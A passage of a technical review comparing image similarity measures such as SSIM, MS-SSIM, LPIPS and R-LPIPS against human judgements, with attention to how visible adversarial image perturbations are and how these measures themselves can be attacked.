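The design probably put the two more sophisticated measures at a disadvantage. SSIM averages its scores over many small windows, and a single pixel affects very few of them, so the smallest SSIM-based distance was probably close to zero, and dividing by it would produce an enormous ratio. The network features came from the same network that the two attacks had targeted. Such attacks work by disturbing a network's activations, so the feature distance should be large even when the visible change is slight. On the macaw, the median feature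 distance was 13.6 for PGD and only 1.8 for scattered red values. This is a good reason not to measure visibility with the features of the network under attack, but it is weaker evidence against features from another network or distances trained on human judgements.

Sen and colleagues also note that they used only three photographs and that participants could return to the original at any time, which a real inspector may not be able to do.

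### Putting people inside the search

An attacker could also ask people which images look closest instead of using a formula. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) describes such an attack, built from an evolutionary search. The program generates a batch of randomly altered images and hides any that the classifier still gives the same label as the original. A person picks the few that look most like the original, and the program generates the next batch from a distribution shifted towards those picks. The attack needs no gradient or numerical distance, but it may take many rounds. A version that altered individual pixels took 180 rounds, compared with three for a version that only darkened the red, green and blue of the whole picture by different amounts.

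To test how much the choice of closest images depended on who was choosing, the researchers recruited 20 participants, all students or researchers. They showed them ten original images, each with up to 20 altered versions, and asked them to pick the five versions closest to each original. By the researchers' measure, participants differed from one another by an average of 0.73 picks out of five, and from the L1 norm's top five by 1.18. L1 therefore predicted a participant's picks less well than another participant's picks did, but still matched nearly four out of five. The researchers report no significance test for the difference.

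L1 did far better here than in the JND experiment, probably because all the altered versions of an image came from a single search and so differed mainly in how strongly the search had changed them, the sort of difference norms rank best. Sen and colleagues, by contrast, compared very different kinds of change.

Salamati and colleagues also thought the images from the human-guided search looked better than those from an L1-guided search, but they did not test this impression with other viewers.

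### Noticing altered faces

Someone who posts portraits online might alter them so that face recognition software cannot match them to a name, but would still want them to look good. Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, tested four such attacks. For each attack, 110 Mechanical Turk workers saw an example of a heavily altered face, then judged ten faces each, some altered and some not. They could answer that they couldn't tell. Eleven workers judged each face, and the researchers checked whether the majority was right. They compared this detection rate with the average L2 norm of the perturbations and with DSSIM, a distance based on SSIM.

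Larger perturbations were generally easier to detect. For the NES attack, the majority judged 47% of the faces correctly when the average L2 norm was 4.5, which is no better than guessing, and 82% when it was 9.1. For the Square attack, the rate was at least 95% once the norm exceeded 11. However, perturbations of equal distance were not always equally visible. At an average DSSIM of 0.033, the majority judged 54% of the faces correctly for the Bandits attack and 71% for Square. Each figure is based on 100 faces, so random error is around five percentage points, and chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap. Changes also seemed easier to see on brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin, as expected from masking.

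Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that L2 and DSSIM are poor measures of visibility because neither has a linear relationship with the detection rate. That standard seems too strict. The detection rate has to level off near chance at one end and near 100% at the other, so even a perfect measure would produce a curve, and it would only need to put the images in the right order. The difference between Bandits and Square at the same DSSIM is better evidence of a mismatch.

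They also found that L2 and DSSIM rise almost together, and suggest that reporting both may be unnecessary. In the Sharif L2 study, however, images at the same L2 distance gave very different results depending on whether the attack started from a high or low SSIM. The two findings are compatible because Sharif and colleagues deliberately varied SSIM while holding L2 fixed, whereas the face attacks were not designed to separate the two. SSIM can therefore contain information that L2 lacks, even if ordinary attacks seldom reveal it.

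### Newer studies, 2025 and 2026

Recent work again finds that attacks with the same L-infinity budget can differ greatly in visibility. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tests attacks on models that process images and text together. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. The researchers told them that exactly half of the images were altered, though all were, and asked them to pick the 20 most altered. Participants picked 84% of the images from one attack, AnyAttack, but only about 30% of those from M-Attack and its successor, M-Attack-V2. Since everyone had to pick half of the images, these figures rank the attacks and do not measure how often people would notice them. Still, if the budget alone determined visibility, participants would have picked about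 half of the images from each attack.

In a separate test, people sorted 25 clean images and 25 images altered by M-Attack-V2. They identified 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. They therefore missed most of the altered images at budgets well above the panda's threshold of 4, but participants in the panda experiment watched the change grow step by step and could go back to the original.

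In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) also asked people to spot altered images. People almost always missed the smallest changes and detected larger ones only some of the time. This supports the idea that a very small L-infinity budget can keep people from noticing changes.

*SCOOTER* (2025) has the widest comparison of alternatives, covering six attacks that do not have to stay within a small norm. Participants rated how real the adversarial images looked, and their ratings were compared with 15 measures that score an image against its original, including LPIPS. For one attack, nearly all the measures correlated moderately with the ratings. For two others, the correlations were close to zero and some were negative. No measure followed the ratings reliably across all six attacks, and the ranking of the measures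 changed considerably between attacks. However, an image can look real without looking like the original. If an attack turns a red car blue, the photograph may still be entirely convincing, and a large distance from the original would be correct. The low correlations therefore count against using these measures to predict realism, but they are weaker evidence that the measures measure similarity poorly.

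Some researchers have become more careful about calling changes imperceptible without testing them on people. *RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports that as the perturbation budget grows from 8/255 to 32/255, average SSIM falls from 0.85 to 0.47 and LPIPS rises from 0.09 to 0.40. Its creators decline to call even the smallest of these changes imperceptible, because a good score on either measure does not show that people cannot see the change.

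## Structural similarity (SSIM): how it works and where it fails

SSIM helped Sharif and colleagues guide their attacks but did badly in the JND test. Its designers had a different purpose, predicting how people would rate damaged pictures, and it is still used for that. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that streaming and social media companies use SSIM and its multi-scale version to control the compression of billions of pictures and videos a year.

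SSIM is based on the assumption that human vision is adapted to extracting structure from a scene, so a measure of how well an image preserves that structure should approximate the quality people perceive (Wang, Simoncelli and Bovik, *Multi-Scale Structural Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, 2003).

### The calculation

Basic SSIM compares two greyscale images. At each position, it takes a small window from both, usually 11 by 11 pixels, gives more weight to pixels near the centre, and calculates five numbers. The means μ₁ and μ₂ measure the brightness of the two windows. The variances σ₁² and σ₂² are the average squared deviations from those means, and their square roots, the standard deviations, measure contrast. The covariance σ₁₂ is the average product of the two windows' deviations. It is positive if the same pixels tend to be lighter than average in both windows, near zero if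 the patterns are unrelated, and negative if pixels that are lighter than average in one window tend to be darker than average in the other.

Three terms compare these numbers:

brightness: l = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)

contrast: c = (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)

structure: s = (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

The brightness and contrast terms equal 1 when the windows match and fall towards 0 as they diverge. The structure term is almost the ordinary correlation coefficient, so it can be negative. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual constants are C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009, with C₃ set to half of C₂. Multiplying the three terms then gives

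SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)).

The score for the whole image is the average over all window positions, and it is 1 only for identical images. *DSSIM* (2022), which uses that name for a version of the index for floating-point data, points out that a negative value requires a negative covariance.

The constants matter most in flat windows. If the original window is perfectly uniform, the covariance is zero, so without C₂ any noise in the copy, however faint, gives a score of 0. With C₂, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives a score of 0.999. Wang and Bovik's universal quality index, an earlier version of SSIM, had no constants.

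The constants also have to match the scale of the pixel values. In the plenoptic software tutorial *Perceptual distance*, a compressed photograph of a parrot scores 0.77 against the original. Multiplying both images by 255 without changing the constants lowers the score to 0.40.

Other settings differ between programs. FFmpeg uses 8 by 8 windows with equal weights and moves them four pixels at a time, whereas libvmaf uses the weighted 11 by 11 window and first shrinks large images. Venkataramanan and colleagues compared a dozen versions of SSIM and called the result a "bendable ruler". The same SSIM threshold may therefore represent different degrees of similarity in different papers.

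### Equal errors with unequal scores

Take a window with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Raising every pixel by 0.1 changes the mean to 0.6 but leaves the pattern alone, so only the brightness term falls:

SSIM = (2 · 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.0001) / (0.25 + 0.36 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.98.

Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead. The noise is uncorrelated with the picture, so the variance doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 while the covariance stays at 0.01:

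SSIM = (2 · 0.01 + 0.0009) / (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.0009) ≈ 0.68.

Wang and Bovik argued against the norms by comparing a brighter copy of an image with a grainy one. Both copies here have a mean squared error of 0.01, and SSIM gives a more plausible answer than the norms do.

SSIM also accounts for masking, in which texture makes noise harder to see. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 on a flat window gives an SSIM of 0.0009 / 0.0018 = 0.50. The same noise on a textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives 0.0809 / 0.0818, or about 0.99.

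Some algebra shows where these differences come from. If two windows have the same mean, then

SSIM = 1 − MSE / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂),

where MSE is the mean squared error within the window. For a pure change of brightness, the divisor is μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁ instead. In the first pair of examples, SSIM divides the same error of 0.01 by 0.61 for the brightening and by 0.031 for the noise.

*Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical analysis of the index, treats this close relationship with squared error as a reason to doubt that SSIM models perception at all. It cites Dosselmann and Yang, who compared a version of SSIM without constants with squared error over the same small windows and found R² values between 0.93 and 1, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the relationship alone doesn't settle the question, because the divisor changes from window to window, so the same error counts for more in some places than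 in others. Whether SSIM models perception depends on how well this weighting matches that of human vision.

### Why 1 − SSIM is not a metric

Researchers who need a distance usually use 1 − SSIM. It is never negative, is zero only for identical images, and is symmetric. But it is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality, so the distance between two images can be greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

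Three uniform grey images with pixel values 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 show that the distance 1 − SSIM violates the triangle inequality. The distance from the darkest to the lightest is 0.077. The distance from the darkest to the middle one is 0.024, and from the middle one to the lightest 0.016, which add up to only about 0.041. The formula squares the difference in brightness, so the distances for two small differences add up to less than the distance for one large difference.

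*Understanding SSIM* reports an earlier proof that taking square roots fixes each part separately, so that √(1 − l) and √(1 − cs) both obey the triangle inequality. For the three grey images, the direct distance becomes 0.277, which is shorter than the detour of 0.284. A square root doesn't change which of two images is closer, so the original violation matters little for ranking candidates. It would matter in a proof that relied on adding distances.

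### The multi-scale version

An 11-pixel window covers more of the viewer's field of view on a coarse screen than on a fine one, so an SSIM score may not match what the viewer sees. In an example from *Understanding SSIM*, a checkerboard of single black and white pixels scores 0.0036 against a plain mid-grey image. On a fine screen, or from far enough away, a viewer may see no difference between the two.

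Multi-scale SSIM (MS-SSIM) compares the images at five sizes. The program calculates contrast and structure at full size, blurs both images, halves their width and height, and repeats. It compares brightness only at the smallest size. If l₅ is that brightness term and cs₁ to cs₅ are the products of contrast and structure from the largest size to the smallest, then

MS-SSIM = l₅^0.1333 · cs₁^0.0448 · cs₂^0.2856 · cs₃^0.3001 · cs₄^0.2363 · cs₅^0.1333.

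A larger exponent gives distortions at that scale more weight. If cs₁ drops to 0.5, the total score falls by about 3%, but the same drop in cs₃ lowers it by about 19%. The first blur and halving turns the checkerboard uniform grey, so only cs₁ is affected, and the score rises from 0.0036 to about 0.78.

Wang and colleagues took the exponents from an experiment with eight people, including one member of the team, an approach they call "rather crude". They made 60 distorted versions of each of ten 64 by 64 pixel pictures, with the distortion confined to one of the five scales and set at one of twelve strengths. Participants chose one image from each scale so that all five looked equally bad. Their choices varied more between pictures than between people, which suggests that the right exponents depend on the content. Everyone also viewed the images from the same distance, at 32 pixels per degree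 of visual angle, so the exponents suit that distance best.

Fractional exponents create a new problem, because a negative number raised to a fractional power has no real value. *Understanding SSIM* warns that software may then return "not a number". This would happen with the shifted stripes from the worked example on norms. At full size, light and dark have swapped places, so cs₁ is −0.996 and MS-SSIM is undefined, even though the two images are identical at every smaller size.

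### How well it predicts human ratings

Wang and colleagues tested several measures on 344 photographs compressed with JPEG or JPEG2000. Between 13 and 25 people had rated the quality of each photograph. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if a measure ranks the images in the same order as the average ratings. An outlier is an image whose predicted rating is more than two standard deviations from its average rating. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is a logarithmic version of mean squared error, so it ranks images the same way.

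| Measure | Rank correlation | Outliers |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.901 | 15.7% |
| SSIM, full size | 0.945 | 7.0% |
| SSIM, images halved once | 0.959 | 2.6% |
| MS-SSIM | 0.966 | 1.2% |

SSIM clearly improves on squared error in this compression test, but squared error also does well. The test is narrow, close to the single-distortion case in which norms rank images best. Halving the size of the images before applying ordinary SSIM gives two thirds of the gain in correlation that MS-SSIM offers over full-size SSIM.

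Other collections, such as TID2013, cover more kinds of damage. TID2013 has 3,000 images, made by applying 24 distortions at five strengths to 25 photographs. The distortions include many kinds of noise, blur, compression, transmission errors and changes in brightness and contrast. The plenoptic tutorial leaves out two colour distortions and finds that MS-SSIM follows the ratings most closely, followed by SSIM and then root mean squared error. Squared error fails most visibly on changes in brightness and contrast, which the SSIM formula handles separately.

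Unlike adversarial perturbations, these distortions do not depend on a classifier. An attacker who must keep SSIM high while fooling a network will tend to find changes that SSIM underestimates. A high average correlation on blurred and compressed photographs is weak evidence of how well SSIM handles those changes.

SSIM's advantage also shrinks on newer data. Seidler, Campbell and Simpson (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)*, tested many measures on a dataset by Zhang and colleagues in which people chose which of two distorted patches was closer to the original. SSIM scored 60.3%, MS-SSIM 61.3% and PSNR 62.9%, while people scored 73.9% and guessing would score 50%. Even on traditional distortions such as noise and blur, SSIM scored only 57.5% to PSNR's 57.3%. On automatically coloured images it scored 52.2%, close to chance, as expected of a measure that usually ignores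 colour.

On two further collections, PIPAL and PieAPP, SSIM's rank correlations with human judgements were 0.50 and 0.30. PIPAL includes the output of image-restoration networks, whose errors can look quite unlike blur or noise. (The printed PSNR results for these two collections are identical to the last digit, almost certainly a copying error, so they can't show whether SSIM beat squared error there.)

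One result from Seidler and colleagues is more favourable to SSIM. It also bears more directly on the choice of a perturbation budget, because it tests whether equal distances mean equally visible changes. They took distortions of similar perceived strength from the KADID-10k collection and checked whether each kind produced the same spread of distances as all kinds together. SSIM was more consistent than PSNR in all eight groups of distortions. SSIM may therefore be a better common scale than PSNR for different kinds of damage without being better at choosing between two similar patches. The JND test suggested the opposite, but its single-pixel changes put SSIM at a disadvantage.

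### Dark, bright and smooth areas

The brightness term produces strange values near black. *Understanding SSIM* compares a black image with one whose pixels are all 2/255, a barely visible difference. The formula gives this pair a score of 0.62, while the same step in mid-grey scores above 0.999. A grey of 26/255 already scores about 0.01 against black, so the scores for the remaining 90% of the brightness range all fall between 0.01 and 0.

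Near white, SSIM understates differences instead. A white image and a light grey one with pixel values of 0.9 score 0.994, although anyone could tell them apart side by side. *Understanding SSIM* treats a score above 0.99 as generally indicating that two images are indistinguishable.

Defenders of the brightness term appeal to Weber's law, by which the smallest noticeable change is proportional to the level it starts from. Venkataramanan and colleagues, who include Bovik, one of SSIM's inventors, show how the formula fits. If the second mean is 1 + Λ times the first and C₁ is negligible, then

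l ≈ 2(1 + Λ) / (1 + (1 + Λ)²),

which depends only on the relative change Λ. *Understanding SSIM* objects that Weber's law describes how a stimulus stands out from its background within one image, and says nothing about differences between two images. There may be a simpler problem too. Ordinary image files already space their values so that equal steps look roughly equal, and dividing by brightness then corrects for the same effect twice. In either case C₁ is not negligible near black, so the derivation doesn't cover the worst examples.

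*Understanding SSIM* makes the same objection to the contrast term, but it seems weaker there, because noise on a texture does appear against that texture in the same image. Variance is still a crude description of a texture. With equal weights, shuffling the pixels within both windows in the same way would change none of the five numbers, so SSIM keeps some of the norms' insensitivity to position. A clean edge between two plain surfaces can have the same variance as dense foliage, and SSIM will discount noise equally in both, though the noise is much easier to see on the plain surfaces. In one of the paper's examples, SSIM is close to 1 along the edges even though the error is large all over the image.

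SSIM's structure term can miss a complete reversal of brightness in smooth areas. *Understanding SSIM* compares a gradual ramp of brightness with its mirror image. At 256 by 256 pixels, the structure term is 0.86, indicating similar structure, even though one ramp gets lighter where the other gets darker. Each window covers so little of the ramp that its variance is tiny and the constant C₃ outweighs the negative covariance. When the same ramp is 64 pixels wide, the term falls to −0.10, and at 16 pixels it is −0.90.

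### Colour

Programs commonly convert colour images to grey before computing SSIM. Green has a weight of nearly 60% in the grey value, red about 30% and blue about 11%, so raising red by 0.2 and lowering green by 0.1 leaves the grey value almost unchanged. SSIM then stays near 1 even though the colour visibly shifts. *Understanding SSIM* shows three pairs of plainly different colours that score about 0.99 and advises against using SSIM on colour images.

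Another method computes SSIM separately for brightness and two colour channels, and weights them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. This penalises colour changes, but only lightly. If both colour channels scored 0.5 and brightness were unchanged, the total would still be 0.9. A colour-difference formula such as CIEDE2000 addresses this fault more directly, but it does not compare patterns, as SSIM does.

### Moved pictures and swapped faces

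SSIM shares the norms' problem with movement. The stripes shifted by one pixel score −0.996 against the originals, while a blank mid-grey rectangle scores 0.004, so SSIM, like three of the four norms, rates the rectangle as closer. The effect is smaller in natural photographs, because neighbouring pixels are more alike, but it can still be large. Sharif and colleagues measured an SSIM of only 0.36 for the slightly moved horse that a classifier had labelled a truck. On a thumbnail 32 pixels wide, a three-pixel shift is more than a quarter of the width of an SSIM window.

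A high score can be just as misleading. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.95 between two portraits that differed by a face swap between the actors Judi Dench and Daniel Craig, but only 0.87 between one portrait and a noisy copy of it. Photographs of two different animals also scored higher (0.89) than one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it (0.77).

The horse example shows that images can be similar without a high SSIM, and the portrait and animal examples show that a high SSIM does not guarantee similarity. No threshold can fix both problems, because any limit low enough to admit the horse also admits the swapped faces. Whether the second result counts as a failure depends on what similarity means, since the two portraits may well look more alike than a clean portrait and a noisy one. SSIM was meant to measure damage to a picture, not who is in it, so it is not enough for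 an attacker who has to preserve a person's identity or a defender who wants the classifier to recognise it.

Complex wavelet SSIM (CW-SSIM) partly corrects the problem with movement by applying a similar formula to wavelet coefficients, which describe local patterns at different sizes and orientations, instead of pixel values. *Understanding SSIM* describes it as more tolerant of small shifts and rotations, but adds that this tolerance is unwelcome in computer graphics, where a game designer wants every edge exactly in place. CW-SSIM would not help with the swapped portraits, where the faces have not moved but belong to someone else.

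## Distances computed from neural network features

SSIM describes each window with five numbers that its designers chose by hand. A neural network trained to recognise objects computes thousands of values from an image, and its training determines what they describe. Engineers who built image generators were already using these internal values to compare images when Zhang and colleagues studied how well such comparisons matched people's judgements. Zhang and colleagues introduced LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which is now one of the standard perceptual distances.

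### How LPIPS works

The calculation needs a trained network, usually AlexNet, an early image classifier. AlexNet processes an image in layers, each of which produces a grid with a list of numbers, called activations, at each position. Each number in the list belongs to a channel, which responds to one kind of pattern. The patterns are simple in early layers, such as an edge at a certain angle, and more complex in later ones. LPIPS uses five layers, with 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 channels.

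To compare two images, a program takes four steps:

1. It runs both images through the network and records the activations.
2. It divides the list at each position by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares), so that every list has length 1.
3. It subtracts one image's list from the other's at each position, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight for that channel, squares the results and adds them up.
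4. It averages these sums over all positions in a layer, then adds the averages for the five layers.

As a formula,

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (yₗₚ − y₀ₗₚ)‖².

Here yₗₚ and y₀ₗₚ are the normalised lists for the two images at position p of layer l, Nₗ is the number of positions in that layer, wₗ is the list of channel weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Suppose a layer had only two channels, with activations (3, 4) in one image and (4, 3) in the other. Both lists have length 5, so dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With both weights at 1, this position contributes 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the second image had (6, 8) instead, it would also normalise to (0.6, 0.8), and the position would contribute nothing. The normalisation removes the overall strength of the response and keeps only the relative strengths of the channels.

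LPIPS adds squared differences, so it can violate the triangle inequality, as 1 − SSIM does. Suppose three images have normalised feature vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.28, 0.96) at some position. With equal weights, the first and second are 0.4 apart, and so are the second and third, but the first and third are 1.44 apart.

Zhang and colleagues learned the weights from people's choices between two distorted patches. A small extra network takes each distorted patch's distance from the original and predicts what share of people chose each one, and training adjusts the 1,152 channel weights to improve the prediction. The weights can't go below zero, since a negative weight would make two images closer the more they differed in that channel. After training, about half of the weights were exactly zero, including 80% of those in the first layer but only 28% in the last. LPIPS therefore makes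 no direct use of most of the simplest patterns that AlexNet detects.

### Agreement with people's choices

The choices come from the collection described earlier, Zhang and colleagues' BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity). It is much more varied than TID2013, with 425 distortions and about 161,000 patches. Some distortions are traditional, such as noise, blur, compression, shifts and warps. Others come from 96 small networks that the researchers trained briefly on tasks such as removing noise or restoring colour, to imitate the faults of image-processing networks. A separate part, used only for testing, contains the output of real software that enlarges images, sharpens video, creates in-between frames or colours grey photographs.

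Five people judged each test example, and a distance earns credit according to how many of them it agrees with. If four of the five chose the first patch, a distance that also favours it scores 80%. The researchers estimated a person's score in the same way. If a share p of people choose one patch, a randomly chosen person agrees with another at a rate of

p² + (1 − p)²,

which is 68% when p is 0.8. The human score is often treated as a ceiling, but it isn't one, because a distance that always picked the majority's choice would score higher.

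The table shows the percentage agreement. The last column averages all six test sets, four of which contain output from real software.

| Method | Traditional distortions | Network distortions | Real software | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 59.9 | 77.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 |
| SSIM | 60.3 | 79.1 | 59.8 | 63.1 |
| Untrained network | 60.5 | 80.7 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| AlexNet, equal weights | 70.6 | 83.1 | 65.0 | 68.9 |
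| LPIPS (AlexNet, learned weights) | 73.9 | 83.4 | 65.3 | 69.8 |
| Another person | 80.8 | 84.4 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

In matching human judgments, LPIPS closes about 60% of the gap between L2 and another person. Most of the improvement comes from AlexNet's original training, since weighting its features equally already gives 68.9% and learning the weights adds less than a point. The network's structure alone is not enough, because a randomly initialized network barely improves on L2. The training does not need category labels either, as a network trained to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs scored 68.1%.

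Zhang and colleagues also adjusted all of AlexNet to fit the judgements. This raised its agreement on the two sets of artificial distortions from 78.7% to 80.6%, but lowered it on real software from 65.3% to 64.3%. They present this as a failure to generalise, which seems strong for a one-point loss, especially as the adjusted network still did much better than L2. A better reason for caution is that all the distances score much lower on real software than on the artificial distortions, though part of that drop arises because the real software comparisons are harder to judge, and people agree less with one another on them too.

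The forced choices seem to measure more than each participant's personal idea of similarity. Across the methods tested, agreement with these choices correlated at 0.93 with performance on the same-or-different test, in which every question has a correct answer. These results are also more favourable to network features than those of the JND experiment by Sen and colleagues, who used features from the network under attack.

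### DreamSim and differences between whole pictures

A 64-pixel patch can show blur or a colour cast but little of a scene's layout or what the objects in it are doing. In 2023, Fu and colleagues introduced DreamSim, a distance meant to account for these higher-level properties as well as texture. They used image generators to produce related pictures that differed in those properties, asked people which were more alike, and trained the distance on the answers.

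*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) allows a direct comparison of DreamSim with LPIPS. People saw three generated images and chose the one that differed most from the others in a stated respect, such as colour or pose. DreamSim agreed with a person's answer 50.5% of the time and LPIPS 46.2%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 67.5% agreement between two people. DreamSim's advantage is modest on this test, which is difficult for both distances because neither can take the stated respect into account.

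### Small changes that mislead the distance

Using LPIPS to study adversarial examples is somewhat circular. Researchers want a perceptual distance because small changes to an image can mislead a neural network, but LPIPS is itself computed with a neural network. It may therefore give a large distance for an invisible change or a small distance for a plainly visible one.

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) used projected gradient descent to alter the BAPPS test patches so that LPIPS would favour the wrong one. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, LPIPS's agreement with people fell from 83.5% to 68.4% on distortions produced by neural networks. On interpolated video frames it fell from 63.0% to 51.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

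With an L2 budget of 1, the drop was at most 8 points. The L-infinity budget allowed much larger changes, because changing every value in a 64 by 64 colour patch by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 3.5. The smaller drop therefore does not mean that LPIPS resists L2 attacks better.

In a second experiment, they searched for the change within an L-infinity budget of 0.05 that moved an image's activations furthest. They used the validation photographs of ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Almost every changed photograph had an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from its original. They took 0.5 from earlier work as the level at which people can see a difference.

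They call changes of this size nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is almost 13 steps out of 255, and people in the panda experiment noticed an adversarial change of 4 steps, so some of these changes may be visible. It is also awkward to use a small pixel norm as proof that a perceptual distance is wrong, since people use perceptual distances because pixel norms are unreliable. The attack on the BAPPS choices has a similar problem, because it assumes that people would make the same choices after the patches had changed.

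The second kind of error matters more for anyone who uses LPIPS to limit an attack, because it lets the attacker make visible changes while staying within the limit. Seidler and colleagues found such errors without trying to fool a classifier. They started from a distorted picture and adjusted its pixels to reduce its LPIPS distance from the original. The distance fell to a level that normally indicates imperceptible differences, but the resulting pictures were covered in artefacts. A small LPIPS distance therefore does not guarantee that two images look alike when a program has searched for images that keep it small, as attacks and counterfactual searches do.

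### Attempts to make the distance harder to fool

An early remedy, E-LPIPS, applies random transformations to the images and combines the resulting LPIPS distances, so a perturbation has to work under many transformations at once. Ghazanfari and colleagues doubt this is enough, because attackers have defeated similar defences for classifiers.

Their own version, R-LPIPS, uses adversarial training. At every step, a program finds the perturbation δ within the budget that does most damage to the prediction of people's choices, then adjusts the distance to predict the original choice anyway:

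minimise over the weights, maximise over δ: loss(G(d(x, x₀ + δ), d(x, x₁)), h).

Here x is the original patch, x₀ and x₁ are the distorted ones, h is the answer people gave, and G is the small network that turns two distances into a prediction. The table compares agreement with people before and after an attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked the first distorted patch, the second, and both together, and the table gives the lowest agreement of the three.

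| Test set | LPIPS | LPIPS, attacked | R-LPIPS | R-LPIPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional distortions | 74.6 | 63.5 | 70.9 | 63.9 |
| Network distortions | 83.5 | 68.4 | 83.0 | 73.7 |
| Enlarged images | 71.4 | 58.5 | 71.8 | 61.3 |
| Sharpened video | 60.9 | 51.7 | 60.8 | 53.6 |
| Coloured photographs | 65.5 | 51.7 | 65.6 | 55.6 |
| In-between frames | 63.0 | 51.5 | 63.3 | 53.8 |
| Average | 69.8 | 57.5 | 69.2 | 60.3 |

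The training barely lowers accuracy on unaltered patches, except for a loss of 3.6 points on traditional distortions. Under attack, R-LPIPS matches human judgments only about 3 points more often than LPIPS does, and less often than plain L2 does on unaltered patches. A version trained against L2 perturbations kept all of the original accuracy but gained only about half as much protection.

Even these figures may be too favourable. An attacker who can change both patches can leave one alone, so attacking both should do at least as much damage as attacking one. On three of the six test sets, attacking both patches did less damage to R-LPIPS than attacking only the second, so the search must have missed stronger perturbations.

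R-LPIPS did better in the ImageNet-100 experiment, where its distances stayed well below 0.5 even when the attack targeted R-LPIPS itself. But the 0.5 threshold was set for LPIPS. Dividing every distance by ten would put nearly all of them below 0.5 without changing which of two images is closer to a reference image. R-LPIPS is robust only if its distances for invisible changes are small compared with its distances for visible ones.

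A later distance, LipSim, offers a provable bound instead of resistance to known attacks. It relies on a network f whose output cannot change faster than its input, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. In its simplest form,

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖ for all images a and b.

If the distance is ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖, then a perturbation of x′ with an L2 norm of r can change it by at most r. For example, if two candidate images have distances of 0.3 and 0.5 from the original, no perturbation of one candidate with an L2 norm below 0.2 can reverse their order.

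The guarantee's usefulness depends on how large a change it covers. An L2 change of 0.2, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour photograph, alters each colour value by about an eighth of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. The condition also keeps the distance from giving much weight to small but important pixel differences, such as the stroke that turns a 3 into an 8, because the network can't amplify them. And the guarantee is stated in the L2 norm, so the pixel norm that the perceptual distance was supposed to replace still determines which changes the guarantee covers.

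Croce and colleagues (2025) computed distances using robust versions of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. Because CLIP has learned from a wide range of pictures and descriptions, it should help with differences in meaning. As with R-LPIPS, though, the robustness comes from training and is not proven, so a stronger attack may still succeed.

### Shifts and rotations

Pixel norms and SSIM both handle small movements poorly. In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) compared six distances with human perception to find out whether network features do better. They first measured how far a natural photograph must be shifted, rotated or enlarged before people can pick out the altered version 75% of the time.

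A distance has no such threshold of its own, because almost any change raises it above zero. The researchers therefore used the TID2013 ratings to convert every distance to a common scale from 0 to 1. Five observers made 1,500 forced choices between originals and distorted images, which put the limit of visibility at 0.44 on this scale. The threshold for each distance is the amount of movement, rotation or enlargement at which that distance reaches 0.44.

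The table gives results for ImageNet photographs, with shifts in degrees of the viewer's field of view. DISTS uses a formula similar to SSIM's to compare network activations. PIM comes from a network trained on video frames taken moments apart, in which objects have often moved slightly.

| Change | People | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS | DISTS | PIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.23° | 0.036° | 0.033° | 0.05° | 0.13° | 0.15° |
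| Rotation | 3.6° | 0.19° | 0.15° | 0.15° | 0.11° | 0.2° |
| Enlargement | 3% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

LPIPS reaches the limit of visibility at a rotation of 0.15 degrees, but people need about 24 times that much rotation to notice it. LPIPS tolerates no more rotation than L2. An LPIPS budget tight enough to exclude visible noise would therefore also exclude many movements that nobody would notice. DISTS and PIM come closest to people on shifts, but the evidence for a good match is weak because each one's margin of error is about as large as its threshold. Neither matches people well on rotation.

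The mismatch varies between images. On handwritten digits, LPIPS reached the limit at a rotation of 3.7 degrees, close to the human threshold. It was far too tolerant of enlargement, reaching the limit at 20% when the human threshold was 3%. Across the four image collections that Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested, no distance matched people on every kind of change.

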